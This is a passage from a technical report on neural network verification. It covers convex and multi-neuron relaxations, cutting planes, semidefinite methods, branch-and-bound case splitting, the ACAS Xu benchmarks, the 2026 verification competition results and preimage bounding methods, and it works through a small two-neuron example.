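where z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2 and the inputs range over the square. With λ = 1/2, each neuron contributes at most 1 and the inputs contribute at most 1, so the bound is again 3. No other prices improve it, even if the two neurons have different ones. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound of this kind always equals the best bound from single-neuron relaxations. Their theorem also covers sigmoids and several other activation functions, for which the tightest convex enclosure takes the place of the triangle.

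Xu and colleagues found that tuned slopes can beat a linear program. This does not contradict the barrier, because that program used fixed intermediate bounds. Zhao and colleagues equate the barrier with the strongest version of the program, which first computes bounds for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, by solving separate linear programs.

Salman and colleagues ran the strongest version on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared it with a fast method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which also relaxes each neuron separately, and with mixed-integer programming, which is exact if it finishes. The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the share of test images that are misclassified or that the method could not prove robust. Where the exact method reached its one-hour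 limit on some images, the table gives a range containing the true error rate.

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Exact method | Linear programs | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
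| For the fast method's bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The linear programs left between 56% and 82% of the gap between the fast method and the true value in the first three rows, and 72% in the fourth. They closed nearly all of the gap only in the last row, on a network that misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits.

Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest radius at which an attack found an error was 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius. Some of that gap may exist because the attack can miss closer errors.

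### Relaxing several neurons together

In the example, the pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2, but |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2. The pair therefore stays inside a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two axes divide the diamond into four pieces, and within each piece both ReLUs are linear. The smallest convex set that contains every possible combination (z1, z2, h1, h2) has five corners:

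(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0).

At each corner, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so it is at most 2 throughout the set. This proves y ≤ 2, the exact bound.

The improvement depends on knowing that the two pre-activations lie in the diamond. If we knew only that each lies between −2 and 2, the joint set would also contain (2, 2, 2, 2). It would then be no smaller than the two triangles taken together, and the bound would still be 3.

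Computing such a set for a whole layer takes exponential time, so practical methods use small groups of neurons. The first, k-ReLU, computes the exact convex set for groups of k unstable neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) is faster because it approximates the set. It bounds the pre-activations in a group and their sums and differences, splits the resulting region into pieces as above, and builds a convex enclosure one neuron at a time. For a single group of four neurons, the exact calculation takes several minutes, while PRIMA's takes less than 50 milliseconds. Even so, its best results came from many overlapping groups of three.

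On an ordinarily trained network with 510 neurons, DeepPoly proved about 160 of 1,000 test digits robust. The k-ReLU method proved 441 at 307 seconds each, and PRIMA proved 510 at 159 seconds each. An attack showed that at most 842 were robust. PRIMA's improvement over DeepPoly comes only partly from relaxing neurons jointly, because PRIMA also used linear and mixed-integer programs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. Comparing PRIMA with k-ReLU is fairer because their setups were similar.

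Joint relaxation also works for smooth activation functions. On a digit classifier with 1,200 neurons and the S-shaped tanh function, PRIMA verified 68 of 100 images and DeepPoly verified 39, but PRIMA took 170 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 0.6. On ReLU networks, single-neuron bounds that are quick to compute are competitive with joint relaxation when combined with case splitting. For a classifier of small colour images, Müller and colleagues verified 446 images in 13 seconds each, while β-CROWN, which uses case splitting, verified 462 in 26 seconds each.

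### Cutting planes

Mixed-integer programming adds a switch t for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ut and h ≤ z − l(1 − t) then describe the neuron exactly. Letting t take any value between 0 and 1 turns them back into the triangle relaxation. At the false maximum of 3 in the example, both switches equal 3/4.

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes some of these in-between solutions. In the example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, showed how to use such inequalities without a linear programming solver. Their method, GCP-CROWN, multiplies each inequality by an adjustable number β ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression being bounded. Since 2 − h1 − h2 is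 never negative,

y ≤ h1 + h2 + β(2 − h1 − h2) = 2β + (1 − β)(h1 + h2).

For β between 0 and 1, the ordinary bound h1 + h2 ≤ 3 then gives y ≤ 3 − β. Gradient steps can raise β to 1, where the bound is exact. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so it is safe to stop the gradient steps early, as with slopes.

Cuts are inequalities that can link neurons in any layers. GCP-CROWN takes them from a commercial-style mixed-integer solver whose own case splitting is turned off. The solver runs on ordinary processors while bound propagation and case splitting run on a graphics processor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had noticed that such solvers could quickly settle some problems on which specialised verifiers ran out of time. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds each. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many problems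 as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

Cuts can also come from case splitting, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses in a method called BICCOS. In the example, if both neurons are on, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so that case is settled. We can exclude it from the remaining search by requiring t1 + t2 ≤ 1. Then h1 + h2 ≤ 2t1 + 2t2 ≤ 2, which settles the remaining cases. This cut removes real runs of the network, but only ones already proved safe. BICCOS handles some benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

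### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU also satisfies the quadratic equation h² = hz, which together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z describes it exactly. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every variable with a vector and every product with a dot product. A variable's value becomes the dot product of its vector with a fixed unit vector e.

The equation h·h = h·z then places h on a sphere with centre z/2 and radius |z|/2, so e·h is at most (e·z + |z|)/2. Adding this up for the two neurons in the example gives

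y ≤ e·x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2.

Each input's square is at most 1, so the vectors x1 and x2 have length at most 1, and the first term is at most 1. The second term is at most √2, which it reaches when x1 and x2 are perpendicular unit vectors. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, about 2.41, which is not exact but is enough to prove y < 2.5. Zhao and colleagues write that getting past the barrier requires explicit on/off variables, but this relaxation has none.

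Salman and colleagues note that triangles can be tighter than semidefinite relaxations when a layer has only one neuron. The larger problem with semidefinite relaxations is computing time. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN proved more images robust than a leading semidefinite verifier did, in about a thousandth of the time. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider full semidefinite methods impractical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

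### Affine-image propagation

Semidefinite methods have an advantage when the input region is a ball, which limits the overall size of a change rather than the change to each pixel. Bounds based on separate intervals have to hold throughout the box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image.

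SDP-CROWN (2025) constrained the values at each layer to a ball or ellipsoid as well as to intervals, and used a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds over the region where the two overlap. But multiplying by a weight matrix generally tilts an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one, which can be far too large if the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin.

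Chiu and colleagues' method, from November 2026, keeps the tilted shape by describing it as the affine image of the previous layer's region. In the small example, this image is the diamond produced from the input square. The method also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds for this shape. Doing this exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so the method replaces that program's main constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check, based on sums of the absolute values in each row of a matrix.

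The next table gives the share of images proved robust against changes of limited overall size, up to a radius of 0.25 for the digit classifier and 32/255 for the colour-image classifier. Both networks were trained against attacks, but neither was trained to limit how fast its output can change. SDP-CROWN does worst on networks trained without such a limit.

| Method | Digits | Colour images | Seconds per colour image |
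|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| β-CROWN, with case splitting | 2.5% | 12.5% | 122 |
| BICCOS, with case splitting | 3.5% | 13.5% | 123 |
| SDP-CROWN | 33% | 9% | 8 |
| Affine-image method | 90.5% | 39.5% | 25 |
| Affine-image method, with case splitting | 96.5% | 49% | 49 |
| Most that any method could prove | 98.5% | 63.5% | |

Without case splitting, the method improved on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 percentage points on networks trained to limit how fast their output changes. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension to boxes, but their main experiments cover only balls, so these gains may not carry over to most other benchmarks, which limit the change to each pixel separately.

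### Which functions allow exact bounds

Different ReLU networks can compute the same function but have different bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues therefore asked which continuous functions with finitely many linear pieces can be computed by at least one ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box (*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, 2023).

For functions of one input, interval arithmetic can be exact if the function never changes direction, but not for |x|. Triangles can be exact for every convex function, and so can CROWN with its lower slopes all fixed at 0 or all fixed at 1. Relaxing a whole layer jointly can be exact for every function of one input, using a single hidden layer. Baader, Müller and colleagues left open whether triangles can also be exact for every function of one input.

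With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds even for max(x, y). The simplest network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the upper line for the neuron is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the sum is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. No larger network gives exact bounds either. Somewhere on the line x = y there is a small neighbourhood in which every neuron either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that, inside this neighbourhood, the single-neuron network has bounds at least as tight as the larger network's, and even those bounds are not exact. The failure is striking because max never decreases in either input, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. The theorem rules out only exact bounds, and even interval arithmetic can achieve close approximations.

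Joint relaxation can bound this function tightly if it also relates the neuron to y. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, and the sum is at most 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that k-ReLU misses this bound because it groups only unstable neurons, and this function has only one.

They also proved, with computer-checked proofs, that joint relaxation has a barrier too. In one of their examples, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1), which any convex set containing those two points must include. The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum over the first layer's possible outputs is 1. At the midpoint it is 0, so even the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately gives a lower bound of at most 0. Increasing the output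 weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network.

Mao and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network and any one input region, there is an equivalent network that joint relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction cuts off the output at its true minimum and maximum, which we have to know already. The same construction makes interval arithmetic exact on one region, as the cut-off version of the small example showed for its upper bound. This weakens the contrast they draw with single-neuron relaxations, which they present as unable to achieve such exactness. The impossibility result for max concerns a stricter requirement, that one network be exact on every box. Mao and colleagues don't determine which functions of several inputs meet this requirement under joint relaxation.

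No convex relaxation short of one covering the whole network is always exact, so a complete verifier must also do something else, such as split the problem into cases. Mao and colleagues proved that if a verifier needs exact bounds in every case, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never requires more cases than single-neuron relaxations do in the worst case, and sometimes requires exponentially fewer. They write that all existing methods that split into cases use single-neuron relaxations, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already combined case splitting with joint relaxation. Fewer cases don't guarantee a faster proof, because each case takes longer to bound with the tighter relaxation.

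## Splitting the problem into cases until the answer is exact

Linear bounds give only y ≤ 3 on the small example network because they must cover both the on and off states of each ReLU. Once we fix a ReLU's state, the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. A complete verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. The number of cases can double with every split, and no known method always avoids this growth.

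### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The question here is whether the input region contains a counterexample. If it does, there is a short way to show it: list which neurons are on, and a linear program quickly finds a suitable input. But finding the right list is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. (Proving that no counterexample exists is the reverse question, which is why Wurm's result about extracted rules says co-NP-complete.)

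SAT ReLU, a set of problems in the annual verification competition, encodes logical formulas in neural networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or not q or r", that must all be true. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable, and two outputs. Weights like the following would work.

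For the clause "p or not q or r", the neuron computes

ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r).

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The other output, y2, rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For each variable x it adds up

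ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true. A verifier that settled every such question quickly would also settle every such formula quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

This encoding also defeats any method that relaxes each neuron separately. When every variable is 1/2, each of the three terms in a clause is also 1/2, so they add up to more than 1 and the clause neuron is 0. Only y2 rules this point out, because each variable adds 1/2 to its true value. But the upper line for ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so y2 can be 0 in the relaxation. The point then satisfies the relaxed constraints for every formula, so without splitting, no choice of slopes can prove that a formula has no solution.

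NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 formulas in 2026.

### Cutting the inputs or the neurons

Verifiers usually organise the cases by branch and bound. The verifier bounds the whole region, and if the bound doesn't prove the property, it splits the region in two and bounds each part. It drops every part it has proved and keeps splitting the others. The property is proved when no parts are left. If the verifier runs out of time, it can still report the worst bound among all the parts, which is a sound bound for the whole region.

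One way to split the problem is to cut the input box into smaller boxes, as Thrun did in one of his searches for rules. Smaller boxes give the neurons narrower limits and therefore tighter lines. In the example network, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives an upper bound of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right half. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The upper bounds for all three boxes are below 2.5, which proves the property.

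Smaller boxes bring the upper bound on y closer to its true maximum of 2, but with these bounds no finite number of boxes proves that y is at most 2. Some box has to contain the corner (1, 1), where h1 is 2. Within that box x1 − x2 takes both signs, so the upper line for h2 is above zero at the corner and the upper bound on y exceeds 2.

The other way is to split on the sign of an unstable neuron's pre-activation. The table splits first on the sign of x1 + x2 and then, where necessary, on the sign of x1 − x2.

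| Case | Upper bound on y | Its maximum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

If h1 is off, only h2 is left, and its upper line never exceeds 2. If h1 is on, the bound stays at 3, so we split that case again. The three cases that remain after the second split prove y ≤ 2, the exact answer.

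Splitting piecewise-linear neurons eventually gives an exact answer. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the output is an affine function of the inputs and all the conditions are linear. A linear program then finds the true maximum for that case and an input that attains it, which is a counterexample if the maximum violates the constraint. But n unstable neurons can produce 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Sigmoids have no linear pieces, so splitting them only reduces the gap between the computed bound and the true maximum.

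Cutting input ranges works best when a network has few inputs. Halving each range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs and 2^784 for an image with 784 pixels. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, cuts input ranges on small networks and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, does both at once.

### Adding the conditions to the bounds

Each bound in the table holds over the whole square, so the proof didn't need the conditions that define the cases, but proofs usually do. For example, in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the largest value of x1 + x2 is 0, but back-substitution maximises over the whole square and returns 2. Wang and colleagues give an example with the same two expressions, where CROWN cannot use the condition x − y ≥ 0 when it bounds x + y.

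A linear programming solver handles such conditions easily, and many earlier verifiers ran one for every case. But these solvers are slow, and they are hard to run on graphics processors. β-CROWN instead adds each condition to the expression being bounded, with an adjustable multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the quantity −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so adding β times this quantity can only raise the total:

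x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 2·|1 − β|. This gives the old bound of 2 at β = 0, a bound of 1 at β = 0.5, and the exact answer, 0, at β = 1. At β = 2 the bound is 2 again, which is loose but still valid. GCP-CROWN later used the same technique for cutting planes, again choosing the multiplier by gradient steps.

In a deep network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier. When back-substitution reaches that neuron's layer, it adds or subtracts the multiplier from the coefficient of the neuron's pre-activation, depending on which side of the split the case is on. This adds little computation. Wang and colleagues proved that if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that uses triangle relaxations and the split conditions. Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can produce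 a tighter bound than that program by also tightening the intermediate bounds.

The multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs at all. Suppose a network has the neurons ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and consider the case where the former is off and the latter is on. This requires x1 + x2 to be at most 0 and at least 1. If both conditions have the multiplier β, together they add

β(x1 + x2 − 1) − β(x1 + x2) = −β

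to whatever we are bounding. Raising β lowers the upper bound below any threshold, so the verifier can discard the case. CROWN by itself can't do this. A verifier that combined it with branch and bound could split every neuron and still have no answer for an empty case, so it needed a linear program as a last resort.

### Thousands of cases at once

Bounding two cases of the same problem takes the same sequence of matrix operations with different numbers, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of cases at once. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 robustness properties of a small colour-image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each property.

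| Bounding method | Choice of neuron | Average seconds | Average number of cases | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split conditions | | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

BaBSR and FSB, explained below, are rules for choosing the next neuron to split on. When both verifiers used BaBSR, the one based on linear programs processed less than one case every two seconds, while β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 per second. In total, β-CROWN processed 500 times as many cases in a tenth of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for the older tools come from their own developers' experiments.

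Case splitting also proved more images robust than the joint relaxations of the previous section. PRIMA proved 510 of 1,000 images robust on one digit classifier, while β-CROWN with splitting proved 699 on the same classifier, taking 102 seconds per image. Some of the improvement came from mixed-integer programming, which used 80% of the time budget to tighten intermediate bounds before the splitting began.

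### Which neuron to split next

A useless split doubles the remaining search because it leaves two cases, each as hard as the original. BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and chooses the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses those estimates only to make a shortlist. It then bounds the two cases that each shortlisted split would produce and keeps the best split. In the table above, changing from BaBSR to FSB cut the number of cases by more than half.

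Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, went further by trying out splits two levels deep. This takes too long every time, so they did it only for the first five rounds of splitting, when a bad choice does the most harm, and then returned to the usual rule.

To score a trial split in Marabou, a later verifier from the group behind Reluplex, they counted how many unstable neurons became fixed as on or off in each of the two cases. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that fixes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a proof has to cover both cases, and a lopsided split leaves one of them nearly as hard as before.

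In α,β-CROWN, lookahead shortened the average time on true properties that needed splitting by 15% to 24% compared with FSB, depending on the network, but it settled only 413 of them instead of 411. The gains in Marabou varied more. On one set of 235 problems, lookahead raised the number settled by BaBSR from 30 to 47, but in two of the twelve comparisons slightly fewer problems were settled with lookahead than without it. The solving time for one hard problem fell from 538 seconds to 66, while the time for an easy one rose from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

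Trial splits can also prove facts that are useful later. If another neuron turns out to be on in both cases of a trial split, it is on throughout the region and doesn't need to be split. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they call it unsound because α-CROWN's bounds can loosen when a neuron's limits tighten. But looser bounds should only make the deduction succeed less often, because the neuron is still on if its lower limits are valid and above zero in both cases.

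### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and five outputs that correspond to possible advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Among other properties, they proved that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These properties cover much larger input regions than the tiny boxes around single images in robustness problems.

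Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, which Thrun had used for his linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output, and temporarily lets them disagree. It then repeatedly corrects a variable that is outside its limits or a pair that doesn't satisfy the ReLU. Each correction can create new violations, which also need correcting. Reluplex only occasionally splits a neuron into its on and off cases, and many neurons never need splitting. According to Katz and colleagues, this can shrink the search by a factor of ten or more. The ACAS Xu networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

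The standard benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 queries. In the original experiments, these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per query so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Three tools settled all 186 queries and found that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

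| Tool | Method | Proved, of 139 | Refuted, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT | Several bounding methods, with splitting | 139 | 47 |
| nnenum | Star sets, with splitting | 139 | 44 |
| Agate | Interval arithmetic, cutting inputs | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | 54 | 38 |

PyRAT needed less than two seconds for most queries. One of the slower queries took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1. Faster hardware must account for part of the improvement since 2017, but a graphics processor wasn't necessary. The nnenum tool proved all 139 true properties without one, on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

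Agate used the loosest bounds in this report and still proved more properties than SuperSimple, which used some of the best. With only five inputs, cutting the box often enough makes even interval arithmetic tight. SuperSimple probably didn't fail for lack of time, since its successful proofs took about 6 to 10 seconds out of the 116 allowed. (Agate's zero comes from a late bug in the way it wrote out its counterexamples.)

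### The 2026 competition

The competition's regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. On each benchmark, the best tool got 100 points and the others got a proportional score, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
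| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. It had the best score, alone or jointly, on all but three benchmarks. Vibecheck, a newcomer written with an AI coding tool, settled only 56 fewer.

The solved counts can be misleading because the benchmarks differ greatly in size. Nearly a third of all the problems concern two small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each, and 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 refutations were on these problems. The scores avoid this distortion by weighting every benchmark equally, but each score depends on the best rival's result. α,β-CROWN lost most of its points on small vision transformers, where it proved 123 of 200 properties and a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a false proof there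 could easily go unnoticed.

The totals don't show progress since 2025 either, because that year's regular track had only 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The rankings are easier to compare. α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT third in both years, while NeuralSAT dropped from second to fourth. For 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers had added domain clipping (explained in the next section), which uses linear constraints to discard parts of a case.

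Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple as a plain baseline that tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the property. It refuted 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. Splitting therefore matters mainly for proofs, since attacks find most counterexamples without it.

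That comparison overstates the effect of splitting, however. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN had one and also used cutting planes and mixed-integer programming. Several image benchmarks also put SuperSimple at a disadvantage because they excluded properties that CROWN could prove by itself. On one of these, the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. On a set of malware classifiers without that filter, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121. SuperSimple's total of 544 may also be slightly too high, because it includes 31 SAT ReLU formulas. If that benchmark's networks resemble the encoding above, no sound method could have proved those formulas without splitting.

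α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsettled, including the other 77 vision-transformer properties and 40 from CIFAR-100. Another 22 came from a new benchmark of 60 problems built from image classifiers that their designers had trained to be easy to verify. Even on those networks, α,β-CROWN had earlier run out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties, with 1,000 seconds for each. On the worst of the six networks it failed to settle 14% of them.

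## Using the output constraint to tighten bounds inside the network

A verifier that splits a problem into cases needs fewer cases if its bounds on the hidden neurons are tight. One way to tighten those bounds is to assume that the property is false, so the output must violate the constraint. This limits the values that the hidden neurons and the inputs can take. Thrun's backward phase did this in 1993 with linear programs, and several current verifiers do it with linear bounds.

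The annual competition's problem format suits this approach. According to Ladner and colleagues, each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

### Enclosing the preimage from outside or inside

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs, within the input region, that the network maps to those outputs. For the property y < 2.5, the preimage of y ≥ 2.5 is the set of counterexamples, so the property holds exactly when this preimage is empty. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Practical methods therefore compute a simpler set that either contains the preimage (an outside enclosure) or lies within it (an inside enclosure).

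Linear bounds give both outside and inside enclosures. In the small example network, y is at most x1 + 2 and, if both lower lines have slope 1, at least 2·x1. Every input with y ≥ 1.8 therefore has x1 + 2 ≥ 1.8, so the strip x1 ≥ −0.2 is an outside enclosure. Every input with 2·x1 ≥ 1.8 has y ≥ 1.8, so the strip x1 ≥ 0.9 is an inside enclosure. The outside strip covers 60% of the square and the inside strip 5%, while the exact preimage of y ≥ 1.8 covers 5.25%.

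If the condition describes a violation, an empty outside enclosure proves the property, and any point in an inside enclosure is a counterexample. A nonempty outside enclosure alone neither proves nor disproves the property.

Inside enclosures can also prove that a condition holds for at least a given share of the inputs, such as 90% of a region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outside enclosure of the same preimage can't do this, since it may include inputs that fail the condition. An outside enclosure of the failing inputs would work, because every input outside it meets the condition. The PREMAP tool improves either kind of enclosure by cutting the region into pieces, using random samples to decide where to cut. The enclosures are valid regardless of which samples are drawn. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev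 and colleagues, 2025) extends the tool to convolutional networks and uses it to study images in which an attacker controls every pixel of a small patch.

### From 3 to 2.4 in the example network

To prove y < 2.5, we need to show that a set containing every counterexample is empty. The first linear bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, is too loose to prove the property, but it implies that every counterexample has x1 ≥ 0.5. We can therefore shrink the box to x1 between 0.5 and 1, with x2 still between −1 and 1.

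In the smaller box, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, where their lower limit used to be −2. The upper line for a ReLU with these limits is 0.8z + 0.4, so

y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8(x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A counterexample would need y to be at least 2.5, so there are none.

This result is consistent with the convex relaxation barrier. On this network, no relaxation of single neurons gives a bound below 3 if the intermediate bounds hold over the whole square. The new lower limit of −0.5 fails at the corner (−1, −1), where x1 + x2 is −2, but it holds for every counterexample, which is enough for the proof. The barrier still applies inside the smaller box, where the triangle relaxation also gives 2.4.

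We can also read the calculation as a case split at x1 = 0.5. The first bound already proves the property for x1 below 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 needs a new bound.

Bounds found this way may not hold over the whole square. In the smaller box, linear bounds also show that y is at least 1, but y is 0 along the whole left side of the square, so a verifier would be wrong to report 1 as the network's minimum output.

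### INVPROP

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, built the output constraint into bound propagation itself. Their method, INVPROP, adds the constraint to whatever it is bounding, with an adjustable multiplier γ ≥ 0. To find a lower limit on x1 + x2 in the example, note that 2.5 − y is zero or negative for every counterexample. Adding γ times this quantity can only lower the total, so

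x1 + x2 ≥ x1 + x2 + γ(2.5 − y) ≥ (1 − γ)x1 + x2 + 0.5γ,

where the last step uses y ≤ x1 + 2. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is 0.5γ − |1 − γ| − 1. This is the ordinary limit of −2 at γ = 0, rises to −0.5 at γ = 1 and falls back to −1 at γ = 2. As with the multipliers in β-CROWN, gradient steps can tune γ along with the slopes of the lower lines.

Kotha and colleagues derive the general formula as the dual of the linear program with triangles. The dual maximises over multipliers instead of minimising over the network's values, and every choice of multipliers gives a sound lower bound. Setting γ to zero turns INVPROP back into α-CROWN.

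Ordinary bound propagation calculates each layer's bounds once, from front to back. With an output constraint, a neuron's bounds also depend on the bounds in later layers, so INVPROP works from the last hidden layer back to the input and repeats the process until the bounds stop improving. Kotha and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x is between −2 and 2 and the output is between 1 and 1.02. The output bounds alone show only that x is at most 1.02. Combined with the input bounds, they confine x to the interval from 0 to 0.01, while Thrun's method would stop at −0.02 to 0.02.

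The main experiments concerned controllers. In one, a network steers an object along a line by setting its acceleration, and the task was to enclose all the states that lead to an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. The best earlier method available, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure about 4,000 times too large. The enclosures are proved, but the volumes are estimated from a million samples. Repeating the passes tightened the hidden bounds by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the final volume by four orders of magnitude. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP's box was 257 times smaller than the one ReBreach-LP found after cutting the problem into 15,625 parts, and took about a third of the time to compute.

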